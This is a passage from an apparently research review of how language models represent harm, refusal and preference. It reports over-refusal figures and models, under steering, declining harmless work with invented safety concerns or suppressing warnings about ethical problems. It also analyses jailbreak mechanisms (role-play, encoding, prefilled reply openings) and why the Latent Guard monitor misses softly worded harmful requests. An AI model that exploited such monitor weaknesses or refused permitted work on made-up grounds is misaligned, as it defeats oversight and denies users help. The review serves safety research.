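The objection does not undermine the result for the harmfulness direction. Adding this direction to an ordinary request leads to refusing words, while adding it in the reply inversion test leads to "Certainly". A direction that simply promoted one set of words could not easily do both, but an estimate of harm would. This is good evidence that the two directions are different and that the harmfulness direction affects the judgement of harm. The other half of the double dissociation, that refusal can change while the judgement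 of harm stays fixed, still lacks a clean test.

### Harm differs by category

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits the previous section's account of several inputs feeding one control for declining. The researchers suggest that it may also help explain why a model fine-tuned to accept unsafe content in one area sometimes starts to misbehave in others. If the training mostly alters a refusal signal that every area shares, it will affect those other areas too. They did not test this explanation.

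In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined what is specific to each category of harm. For each of 11 categories, they found a harm direction from 100 pairs of prompts matched in topic and form, such as a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow cannabis and one to grow tomatoes. They then subtracted the part that lay along a general harm direction, leaving a "category residual" perpendicular to general harm at that layer. They added each residual to the states for harmless instructions and used a version of the reply inversion test to see whether the verdict changed.

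Some residuals had large effects on the verdict and others almost none, and their order was nearly the same across the three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between pairs. The residuals for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three. The models were less similar in how often each residual caused a refusal, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. This suggests that different models form similar estimates of harm but connect them to refusal differently.

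Within a model, the residuals that raised verdicts of harm most also tended to cause the most refusals, but Qwen2.5-7B had exceptions. Its hate and violence residual raised the rate of "Certainly" by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases, while its illegal activity residual raised that rate by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. The hate and violence result is more notable because Park and colleagues steered more tokens, including the template's closing symbols, when they measured refusals than when they asked for a verdict.

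Jamies's objection applies here in reverse, since a direction that promoted "Certainly" would also raise the verdicts without producing refusals. This explanation is less likely than it was for "No", because the researchers steered only the instruction's tokens inside the question, not those just before the answer.

A direction that is perpendicular to general harm where researchers add it can still move the model's state towards general harm at later layers. Most of the residuals did this, and by more than random perpendicular directions did.

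### What survives retraining

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had little effect on the models' internal representation of harmfulness. This suggests that the harm signal is not only an early form of the decision to refuse, because training a model to stop refusing should then have weakened it.

This separates the signal from the decision, but it doesn't show what the signal represents. Retraining changes the replies but not the wording of the requests, so a signal that mainly tracked alarming words would survive it just as well as one that represented a judgement about consequences. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Li and others argue that a difference in means taken at the instruction token can reflect word choice.

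### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used their finding to build a safety monitor called Latent Guard, which flags a request when the model's own states place it nearer the harmful cluster. Mishra and colleagues rebuilt the monitor and give its exact rule. It takes the difference of cosines described above at every layer, using the states at the last instruction token, and flags the request if the average over layers is zero or more. The reference averages come from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. The monitor adds almost no computation because the model already computes these states.

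In the original results, Latent Guard matched or beat Llama Guard 3 on several kinds of jailbreak and also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused. The largest reported gap was on persuasion prompts, which add an appeal or a justification to a harmful request. With Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

The persuasion prompts in that comparison were all harmful, so accuracy on them is the share that a monitor flagged, and a monitor that flagged every request would score 100%. The jailbreak had also worked on all of them, so the model's own refusals had caught none. Testing whether reading the internal states adds anything requires comparing monitors that raise the same number of false alarms, on requests that include some the model refuses.

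Mishra and colleagues tested harm monitors on reworded requests, including persuasive framings and jailbreak wrappers. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. Monitors that read the last instruction token did poorly on persuasive framings, catching fewer harmful requests than the model refused. In all 15 models, a simple classifier that used only word and word-pair frequencies ranked requests by harm better than the original Latent Guard. More flexible probes on the same internal states did about as well as classifiers trained on ordinary sentence embeddings, which are computed without access to the model.

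Readings at the last prompt token detected harmful requests better than the reading most independent of the model's behaviour. They caught 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's refusals. But those readings follow the model's decision, and part of their gain over the refusals came from replies that did refuse or hedge, but without any of the stock phrases the researchers counted as refusals.

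A related experiment suggests that refusal depends on how directly a request is worded. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt forms, keeping the intent the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two independent graders both found at least one harmful answer, so the difference was not because the indirect versions asked for something milder.

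Karne's version of Latent Guard, with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 24% of those it answered. The harm reading itself was lower for answered requests. Measured in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary prompts, it averaged 3.1 to 4.9 for refused requests, depending on the wording, and 1.2 to 1.5 for answered ones. Among indirect requests, the average answered request was therefore slightly closer to the ordinary prompts than to the refused requests.

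That seems to conflict with the original clustering, in which harmful requests that a model accepted were still grouped with other harmful requests. The studies used different models, and Karne deliberately softened the wording, so each result may hold for the requests used in that study. Together they suggest that a model sometimes recognises harm and complies anyway, and at other times complies because it barely recognises the harm.

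Karne also found that wording alone can change a classifier's verdict. Karne added the average difference between blunt and indirect versions of requests to the internal states of Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier. This raised the share of answered indirect requests that it flagged from 26% to 100%. A shift computed only from harmless requests had nearly as large an effect, so the classifier had evidently learned to treat bluntness as a sign of harm. The harm reading in Gemma also rises with bluntness, so at least part of it may be a response to blunt wording rather than a judgement of harm.

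### From harm to permission

Models can also recognise something without acting on it in cases that don't involve harm. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied maths and coding questions that have no valid answer, in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The models often answered these questions even though they represented them as unanswerable, along a direction nearly perpendicular to their safety-refusal directions. Steering along the unanswerability direction changed how the models handled such questions, so a model can apparently have a usable signal that a question has no answer without connecting it to refusal.

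None of these findings concerns permission. Zhao and colleagues' models refused harmless requests by mistake, not because a rule forbade them. Mishra and colleagues ran their models without a system prompt, so no company's instructions applied. An estimate of harm is also different from a moral verdict. Reblitz-Richardson found that most of the harm direction in GPT-OSS lies outside the part of the model's state that carries moral content, although the two overlap more in OLMo-3.

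The airline's customer-service assistant would make a better test. Its rule against discussing the weather comes before the customer's question about fog, so the model has already processed the rule when it reaches the last instruction token. If the harmfulness belief rose at that token, it would be responding to prohibition as well as to danger. If only the refusal belief rose, the rule would have to cause refusal through something other than the harmfulness belief.

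Zhao and colleagues did not measure preference either. They measured refusals and verdicts about harm, but never which of two permitted tasks a model would choose. Their results would therefore look the same whether a model refuses whatever it dislikes enough, with harm as one reason for dislike, or refuses whatever a rule forbids, with harm as the trigger for the rule. In both cases, adding the harmfulness direction would make the model refuse to help with a cake, and it would answer "Certainly" when asked whether baking it could cause harm.

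## Why jailbreaks succeed when the model recognises harm

In some jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues found a high harmfulness belief but a low refusal belief, so the failure came after the model recognised the harm and before it began to reply. Other jailbreaks work earlier, by keeping the model from recognising the harm, or later, once the reply has begun. Teaching a model to recognise more kinds of harm won't do much to defend against jailbreaks in which it already recognises the harm and answers anyway.

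*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translates a medical model's internal signals into words, both while the model reads a request and while it writes a response. During reading, a safety concern appeared for all six harmful requests that the model answered, 11 of the 14 that it refused, and none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only during writing, for all 14 refused requests and none of the six answered ones. The samples are tiny, but a safety concern during reading clearly did not determine whether the model refused.

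### Which signal each attack lowers

*HARC*, published in July 2026, compares how three families of jailbreak affect the two signals. It computes a direction for each signal from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the same tokens Zhao and colleagues used. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions peaks around layer 12 of 32, then falls through layers 20 to 28, where the directions are nearly perpendicular. In those layers, a prompt can change one signal without much effect on the other.

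The table gives the pattern at layer 27 for prompts that succeeded as jailbreaks, with plain harmful requests for comparison.

| Type of prompt | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Harm signal during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Role-play | High | Low | High |
| Rewritten request | Lower than for harmless prompts | Raised | High |
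| Encoded request | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Moderate |

Role-play is the clearest case of a model recognising that a request is harmful and still not refusing it. When a request is encoded, the model shows little sign of recognising the harm before it replies.

The rewritten requests don't fit the paper's summary, which is that successful attacks lower the refusal signal before the reply begins. In Llama, these requests raised the signal on average, and the model still complied. The signal may have been low for many of the individual requests. If it wasn't, something later can override it.

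The pattern is also less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B. The cosine between the two directions does not peak in the middle layers and stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network. Role-play and rewritten prompts both had moderate to high readings on both signals. So the evidence that some jailbreaks attack refusal while others attack recognition comes mainly from Llama.

A low harm reading can also depend on which token researchers probe. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examined jailbreaks that a probe had missed at the final token of the prompt. In 87 cases for Llama, 65 for Mistral and 127 for OLMo 3, the researchers could locate the harmful request inside the longer prompt, and the same probe could detect harm at the request's own tokens. The models had apparently represented the harm there, but the evidence had weakened by the final token. Some of the rewritten requests in *HARC* might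 also produce higher harm readings at other tokens.

### Recognising harm during the reply

To study the reply itself, *HARC* averaged the model's states over the reply's first 32 tokens. It defined a new harmfulness direction as the average for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones, and a new refusal direction as the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies. On these directions, the replies to successful role-play and rewritten prompts grouped with ordinary harmful replies. Replies to encoded prompts had weaker readings but still differed from harmless replies. The paper concludes that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, but too late to change how it responds.

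That conclusion probably goes further than the measurement supports. Harmful and harmless replies differ in subject and vocabulary, so a direction that separates them could reflect the topic of the text rather than a judgement about it. The researchers also measured each group's signal at the token where it peaked, which biases the results upward.

In some jailbreaks, the model fails to recognise harm both before and during its reply. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) studied an attack that spreads a request over a conversation. It found that models often represented their own replies in these conversations as more benign than harmful, increasingly so as the number of turns grew.

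### Training both signals to rise together

If role-play leaves the harm signal high and lowers only refusal, one remedy is to train the model so that the two rise together. *HARC* does this by fine-tuning a small set of added weights, about 1% of the size of the model. Let *p*(harm) be the cosine between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and *p*(ref) the cosine between the state at the template symbols and the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, the training minimises

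L = max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(ref))

with the margin *m* set at 0.5. This is a hinge loss, which means that each term is zero once its signal reaches the margin and grows steadily as the signal falls below it. A prompt with *p*(harm) = 0.6 and *p*(ref) = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so the training pushes only the refusal signal up. For harmless prompts the loss is max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(ref)), which pushes both signals down to zero or below. The same losses apply to the averaged states from the reply. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

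The paper calls this coupling, but the loss adds two separate terms, and neither makes refusal depend on the harm signal. A model could satisfy both by learning two unconnected responses to the training prompts. Better evidence of a link comes from attacks outside the training set. After training, role-play and rewritten prompts moved close to ordinary harmful requests on both signals.

The researchers measured how often four attacks succeeded, and tested for over-refusal partly with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They compared a model trained with the full method to one trained only to write refusals to the same harmful prompts.

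| Model and measure | Original | Refusal training only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | 0.109 | 0.239 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success | 0.632 | 0.257 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, over-refusal | 0.091 | 0.339 | 0.026 |

Attack success fell 4.67-fold in Llama and 4.75-fold in Qwen. A language model graded each reply from 1 (declines) to 5 (complies fully), and the researchers rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, Llama's average fell from about 2.7 to about 1.4. A model that gave vague, half-helpful answers to every attack would score 0.5 without ever complying fully, so the score is not the share of attacks that worked.

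Much of the fall in attack success came from ordinary refusal training. On three of the four attacks, the researchers also tested a version that kept the two further terms but dropped the hinge losses. It produced about 70% of the full method's improvement in Llama and about half in Qwen. Adding the hinge losses reduced attack success further. It also reduced over-refusal, which is unusual because training a model to refuse harmful requests tends to make it refuse more harmless ones. Applying the hinge losses to both the prompt and the reply did not lower attack success more than applying them to the prompt alone.

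The reduction in over-refusal did not appear in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, attack success fell from 0.618 to 0.064, but over-refusal rose from 0.048 to 0.065 on the alarming-sounding prompts and from 0.020 to 0.074 on a second test. In Qwen-2.5-72B, over-refusal on the second test rose from 0.027 to 0.148.

Encoded requests remained the hardest, with attack success falling only from 0.350 to 0.290 in the smaller Llama. The paper attributes this to the loss giving almost no push to a state with no component along either direction, but the reverse is true. The gradient of the cosine between a state *h* and a direction, taken with respect to *h*, has size sin θ/|h|, where θ is the angle between them, so it is largest at a right angle. A more likely explanation is that the training set contained few or no encoded requests, and that the model represents them too much like harmless text for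 the training to generalise to them.

The researchers didn't test attacks designed to defeat the method, and they found that a fairly small amount of harmful fine-tuning undoes it.

### Changing only the opening of the reply

Some attacks leave the request unchanged and manipulate only the opening of the model's reply, which the model must then continue. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied these attacks in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model now answered still scored an average of 0.975 on a harm probe at the last prompt token, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

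A language model computes the state at each token only from that token and the ones before it, so nothing in the reply can change the states of the prompt. As Kwon points out, the harm reading must therefore be identical with and without the attack. The scores show that the model had a strong harm reading before the attack, but they don't test whether it still recognises harm under attack.

The full attack can't show whether a stronger harm reading makes refusal more likely, because the model answers nearly every request. Kwon therefore used a weaker version, under which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. The harm score predicted which were refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance. Prompt length and the number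 of alarming words had almost no predictive value. The harm reading therefore seems to have some influence on whether the model refuses, though the sample is small.

Kwon then added the harm direction to the model's states during the reply, which restored refusal in only 48% of cases. Random directions of the same size restored it in 14% on average, but they ranged from 0 to 60%, so at least one did better than the harm direction. When Kwon computed the harm direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

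A more drastic version of the experiment replaced the whole state at the start of the reply with the average state for harmful requests. This restored refusal every time, but so did using the average state for harmless requests. The result therefore shows little, because any large disruption at that point apparently stops the model from continuing what it had begun.

Adding the harm direction over only the first half of the reply (the imposed opening plus about seven generated tokens) restored 42%, about the same as adding it throughout (41%). Adding it over only the second half restored 6%, even at double strength.

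Kwon also tested how the opening continues to influence the reply, by stopping the reply's early tokens from drawing on it. This cut raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while an equally large cut elsewhere in the prompt gave a refusal rate of 1%. In a version of Qwen with no safety training, and so no refusals to suppress, the same cut lowered the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while the control cut left it at 64%. The attack therefore works largely because language models continue text in the way it started, and much less because it switches off a safety mechanism. Safety training still has some effect. When the cut made compliance less likely, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusing words as the model without safety training did.

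Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, which gives them more time to shift towards or away from refusing. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) applied a refusal probe throughout that process. In poorly aligned models, the probe's score rose and stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so its high score during the reasoning may have reflected recognition of harm rather than an intention to refuse. In that case, the drop would mark the point where this recognition stopped affecting the output.

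*First Token Matters* (2026) found that in the deep layers of reasoning models, agreeable opening words displaced refusing ones whether or not the model later refused. A weak refusal signal at the start of the reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

### How far researchers have located the break in role-play

Role-play changes the prompt, so here the harm reading could have changed and its survival is a real finding. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They measured the difference between the average states of the two groups, first for plain requests and then inside role-play prompts. If *r* is the plain difference and *d* the role-play difference, their score is

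(d·r)/(r·r)

A score of 1 means the role-play difference is as strong along *r* as the plain difference, and a score of 0 means it has no component along *r*.

In the late layers of three models, most of the distinction between harmful and harmless survived at the request itself but was lost at the tokens that introduce the reply. The score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request and only 0.09 to 0.14 at those tokens. These figures are for requests that the model refused when plain but not under role-play. The researchers call this loss "safety-relay attenuation".

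The score was also low, at 0.26 to 0.30, for requests that the model still refused under role-play. Role-play removed about 70% of the distinction even when the attack failed. This suggests that refusal depends on whether the score passes a threshold, or on other signals besides the score. Part of the decline may be unrelated to safety, because the tokens before the reply come after the role-play text and carry information about all of it.

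The comparison was also flawed because, in every model except Gemma, the plain prompts included a standard system message and the role-play prompts did not. Gemma's scores showed the same pattern without that difference, with 0.80 for the request and 0.11 before the reply.

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B responsible, concentrating on attention heads, which move information from one token to another. They took the outputs of three heads in one layer from a run without the fictional scenario and inserted them into a run with it. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points on requests they had kept aside for testing. Random groups of heads did not have this effect. The reverse swap raised compliance by only about 20 points, so these heads are not the whole explanation.

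For the prompt's closing instructions, the most influential component was instead a feed-forward module in an earlier layer. A group of attention heads two layers after the module also had a sizeable effect. The module did not appear to work through these heads, because its effect did not change when the researchers held them at their original outputs. They therefore claim to have found components that influence refusal, but not a pathway.

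It is also unclear what the three heads respond to. Swapping their outputs between an instruction to act out an activity and an instruction to analyse it changed compliance, as expected if the heads distinguish doing from discussing. But swapping their outputs between two wordings of the instruction to analyse also changed compliance.

Steering was even less selective. Moving each model's internal states towards their average when the scenario was absent reduced harmful compliance in all four models. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so in Gemma, at least, the edit mostly made the model refuse requests whether or not they were harmful.

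### One direction or a distributed decision

Studies of single directions and studies of jailbreaks seem to describe refusal differently. Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off with one direction. Kwon took harmful requests that all faced the same weakened attack and looked for a direction that separated those the model refused from those it answered. The best direction had an AUC of 0.73, and steering along a direction of this kind restored no refusals. A full linear probe on the same states reached about 0.85. Kwon concludes that no single direction captures the decision.

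Both results come from reading a state along one direction, but one direction is a difference in means and a linear probe learned the other. Suppose the first number in a state is the decision, +1 or −1, plus a disturbance caused by the length of the request, and the second number is the disturbance alone. If length is unrelated to the decision, the difference in means points along (1, 0), and a reading along it includes the disturbance. A probe can learn the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the disturbance and reads the decision exactly.

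Kwon's result therefore shows that subtracting averages misses some of the information about the decision. That information may well be spread over many features, since three principal components (the directions of greatest variation) reached an AUC of only 0.74, but one weighted sum of the features predicts the decision fairly well. The estimate of the probe's advantage comes from 70 requests and has a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.33. The probe had no advantage in SmolLM2, the model with the weakest refusals.

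Joad and colleagues found that removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal broadly, while removing a safety direction did not, which suggests a common component. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly finds separate directions for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety, either of which raises refusals in general. By contrast, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) argues for separate circuits in Gemma-2-9B. It divides the refusal direction into one part for unsafe content and another for deflections in which the model talks about itself. If both parts fed a shared mechanism late in the network, their effects should merge there, but they stayed mostly distinct up to layer 31. They overlapped somewhat at that layer, so the evidence against a shared final stage is not strong.

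In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) found an attention head at middle depth in each of Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B that appears to start the process of refusing, and later heads that strengthen it. Disabling the starting head weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma, but had a much smaller effect on behaviour. Phi still refused all 30 test requests, so it has other ways to reach a refusal even if this head normally triggers one. When Frank altered 26 heads across several layers, Phi refused 18 of 30.

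These findings fit the earlier account, in which several inputs feed one refusal score, if the model also revises that score as it begins to reply. A direction that moves the score need not explain why the model refused one harmful request and answered another, because that depends on the inputs. Revising the score during the reply would also explain how rewritten requests in *HARC* could raise the refusal signal before the reply began and still get an answer.

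Harm is probably the main input to refusal for the requests in these studies. Kwon separated harm from alarming vocabulary and found that Qwen refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. Kwon had earlier found a cosine of only about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction, and had concluded that refusal depends on something other than harm. Kwon withdrew that interpretation after finding that mistaken refusals of harmless but alarming prompts had distorted the refusal direction. Other studies that infer separation from a low cosine could have the same problem.

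Reblitz-Richardson's swaps of moral content support a similar view of OLMo-3, but not of Llama-3.1. Swapping a larger part kept increasing the effect on OLMo-3's moral judgements, while the effect on its refusals levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, could refuse or comply depending on the reasoning it wrote first, so even a correct harm reading did not determine whether it refused.

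Harm cannot be the only possible reason for a model to refuse, because companies and governments also want models to avoid harmless subjects. Frank's test cases include politically sensitive questions in Chinese. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) argues that models learn to detect these topics separately from learning how to respond to them. Probes identified the sensitive questions with 94 to 99% accuracy in four models that treated them very differently. One model produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, and another answered accurately in 88%. Like the airline's ban on discussing the weather, these questions could show whether a model's harm reading stays low when the model declines a forbidden but harmless request.

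## How preferences are represented and how they reach refusal

Many of the results so far would look the same if models simply refused whatever they disliked enough. Testing whether preferences affect refusal requires a measure of preference that does not come from refusals, so researchers use the choices a model makes between two options.

### From choices to a score

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer. To turn the choices into scores, they assumed that each option *x* has a value that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). A model picks *x* over *y* when *x* happens to have the higher value, so

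P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The mean μ is the option's utility.

Suppose a model picks writing a short story over sorting 160 names 84% of the time, and sorting the names over writing a phishing email 93% of the time. For simplicity, let every variance be 1/2, so that the square root of the sum of any two is 1. The utility gap is then 1 for the first pair, because Φ(1) = 0.84, and 1.5 for the second, because Φ(1.5) = 0.93. If sorting scores 0, the story scores 1 and the phishing email −1.5. These scores predict that the model would pick the story over the phishing email with probability Φ(2.5), or 99.4%, though nobody has run that comparison yet. With thousands of options, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely, and researchers check the scores against choices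 they held back.

A model's preferences may not fit on a single scale. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores for the three options could reproduce its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of such a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models.

However, utility scores can't show whether a model has a hard constraint. Only the gaps between scores matter. Adding 10 to all three scores above changes no prediction, so no point on the scale marks where forbidden tasks begin. If a model never chose the phishing email over any alternative, the email's best-fitting score would fall without limit. But researchers compare each task with only a few others, about 15 in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early write-up of the project by Gilg and colleagues. A task that lost all 15 comparisons would get a very low score whether a rule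 excluded it or the model merely disliked it.

The scores may also predict little of what a model does outside the choice test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted, on average, 94% of held-out choices across seven models. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the piece written for the higher-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When simply urged to try hard, the models produced the preferred piece 76.8% of the time, so they were able to write better.

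Pieces written for an outcome chosen to be harmful did turn out worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces written for no stated outcome. The test of preference was weaker, because most of the low-utility outcomes were still good ones, such as saving lives in a country the model ranked low. The difference between the two results therefore may not show that harm affects behaviour in a way that preference does not.

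Models' preferences may be more closely tied to what they refuse than to how well they write. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues found in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The correlation with refusal could arise because training made the same requests both disliked and forbidden. To show that preference causes refusal, researchers need to change the preference and test whether refusals change too.

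### A direction that predicts choices

Gilg and colleagues measured the preferences of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B over tasks that the models then had to carry out. The 6,000 tasks came from real conversations, general instructions, competition mathematics, prompts involving conflicting values, and BailBench, a set of requests that Ensign and colleagues built to represent situations in which some models leave the conversation. They fitted a linear probe to the utilities of 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 more to tune it, and tested it on the last 1,000. The probe had to predict each task's utility from the model's state when the task was presented alone, before the model was offered a choice.

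On the test tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of the training data and tested on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. The text-encoder probe did worse in both models, especially on the left-out topics. Part of the signal comes from the original training on text. In the early write-up, a probe trained on Gemma before its training as an assistant reached 0.63 on left-out topics, compared with 0.82 for the finished assistant. The gap was largest for safety-related topics, mathematics and coding.

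The probe could still have learned harm or refusal instead of preference. In Gemma, it reads the template symbol that closes the user's turn, and in Zhao and colleagues' models the states after the user's text already reflected the coming refusal. The three least-preferred tasks that Gilg and colleagues list for the default assistant are all harmful. But when they refitted the probe without the BailBench requests, which made up 400 of the 4,000 training tasks, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Dropping the general instructions instead lowered the similarity to 0.71, partly because there were more of them. The preference vector therefore doesn't depend mainly on the BailBench requests, although other sources also contained some harmful tasks.

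Better evidence comes from changing what the model prefers while keeping the tasks the same. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics, added a reply that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of the reply. For the default assistant, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play a character who takes pleasure in cruelty, the harmful versions scored 1.15 points higher. The requests and replies were just as harmful as before, so if the probe measured only harm, the difference should not have reversed.

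The probe might have responded to the wording of the persona prompt, which was part of the text. To help test this, the text encoder's scores can be compared with the probe's. Under the evil persona, the encoder's gap between harmful and harmless shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not change sign, so the wording alone can explain much of the shrinkage but apparently not the reversal. The reversal occurred only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the gap shrank without reversing.

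The same probe could partly predict what other personas would choose. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but when the assistant's probe was applied to the model's states as it played the evil persona, the probe's predictions correlated at +0.24 with that persona's utilities. This suggests that the two personas share part of a representation of what is good to do, although the probe accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The result is also fragile, since the early write-up tested an earlier probe on the same character in the same model and reported −0.16. Transfer between less extreme personas was stronger.

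### From valuing a task to choosing it

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task in a pair and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Gemma's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest steering against it to about 0.99 with the strongest steering towards it. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and the refusal rate stayed near its usual level.

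The early write-up found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model was already undecided. The difference is probably due to the choice of layer, since the early experiment used the direction from layer 31, while the later paper found that steering works at layers 17 to 26.

Gemma apparently assigns a value to each task as it reads it, then stores its choice at the end of the prompt. In a further experiment, the researchers took the state of the closing symbol from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order and pasted it into the original prompt. This reversed the model's choice in 57% of cases, and the effect came from layers just after those where steering works. On a smaller set of prompts, the swap succeeded 84% of the time, but only 31% when both tasks were replaced with unrelated ones. So roughly a third of the effect was a signal to choose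 whichever task was in a certain position, and the rest depended on the preferred task being there.

The vector can change which task Gemma chooses, but Gemma does not need it to choose. After the researchers projected it out, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. Another probe, trained on what remained, could still predict preferences on familiar topics, though not on new ones. Gemma seems to represent its preferences in other ways too, so removing this one vector would probably not stop them from influencing its behaviour.

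### What the preference signal does to refusal

A model offered two tasks can avoid one it dislikes by doing the other, but a model given a single request can avoid it only by declining. Gilg and colleagues found that raising the preference signal increased Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, counting only replies that contained what the user had asked for. Lowering the signal reduced compliance with benign requests from 100% to 70% and with sensitive ones to 35%. Gemma explained some of these refusals with invented safety concerns.

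This is evidence against the rule being insulated from preferences. An insulated rule would hold however attractive the request became, but Gemma complied in most of the harmful trials, as though its rule were a penalty that a strong enough preference could outweigh.

The preference vector might instead have changed how harmful the model judged the request to be. Gemma could have a strict rule against harmful requests but judge a request less harmful when the vector makes it seem good. The rule would then be applied correctly to a wrong judgement, so shielding the step that applies it from preferences would not prevent the failure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask the steered model whether the request is harmful. Preference has outweighed the judgement if the model answers yes and complies anyway, and has changed the judgement if it answers no.

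A second experiment gives some support to the idea that the preference signal affects the model's judgement. Gilg and colleagues wrote long business prompts that concealed an ethical problem, such as an executive tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and versions that replaced the problem with a routine detail. Gemma normally pointed out the problem, but raising the preference signal on the passage that contained it suppressed the warning. Lowering the signal on the routine detail made the model report a nonexistent ethical problem in 49% of trials, compared with none without the intervention. Lowering it on a neutral passage elsewhere in the prompt did so in 2%.

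Those warnings are statements about a passage, not refusals, so a change in the tendency to refuse would not easily explain them. The invented reasons for refusing are weaker evidence, because steering a model to refuse also produces them. Under such steering, Gemma 7B generated text calling yoga dangerous, and *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports that Gemma-2-9B generated the same claim about learning Spanish.

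The preference vector differs from the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Adding more of the refusal direction increases refusal, but the preference vector can lead to refusals at both its low and high ends. On open-ended prompts, the model declined harmless work as unsafe at the low end and turned work away as beneath it at the high end. When asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, it answered 0 at one end and 12 at the other. A direction that controlled only refusal would not produce these opposite attitudes. But the evidence from the high end is limited to a few examples, and Gilg and colleagues report only "at least one instance" of such a refusal in describing the safety test.

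### Other explanations for the loss of refusal

Part of the effect could come from pushing the model hard in any direction. The safety test, unlike the choice test, had no random directions for comparison. That comparison matters because in Kwon's experiments at least one random direction restored more refusals than the harm direction did. Refusal also responds to many different inputs, as Joad and colleagues found with their 11 directions.

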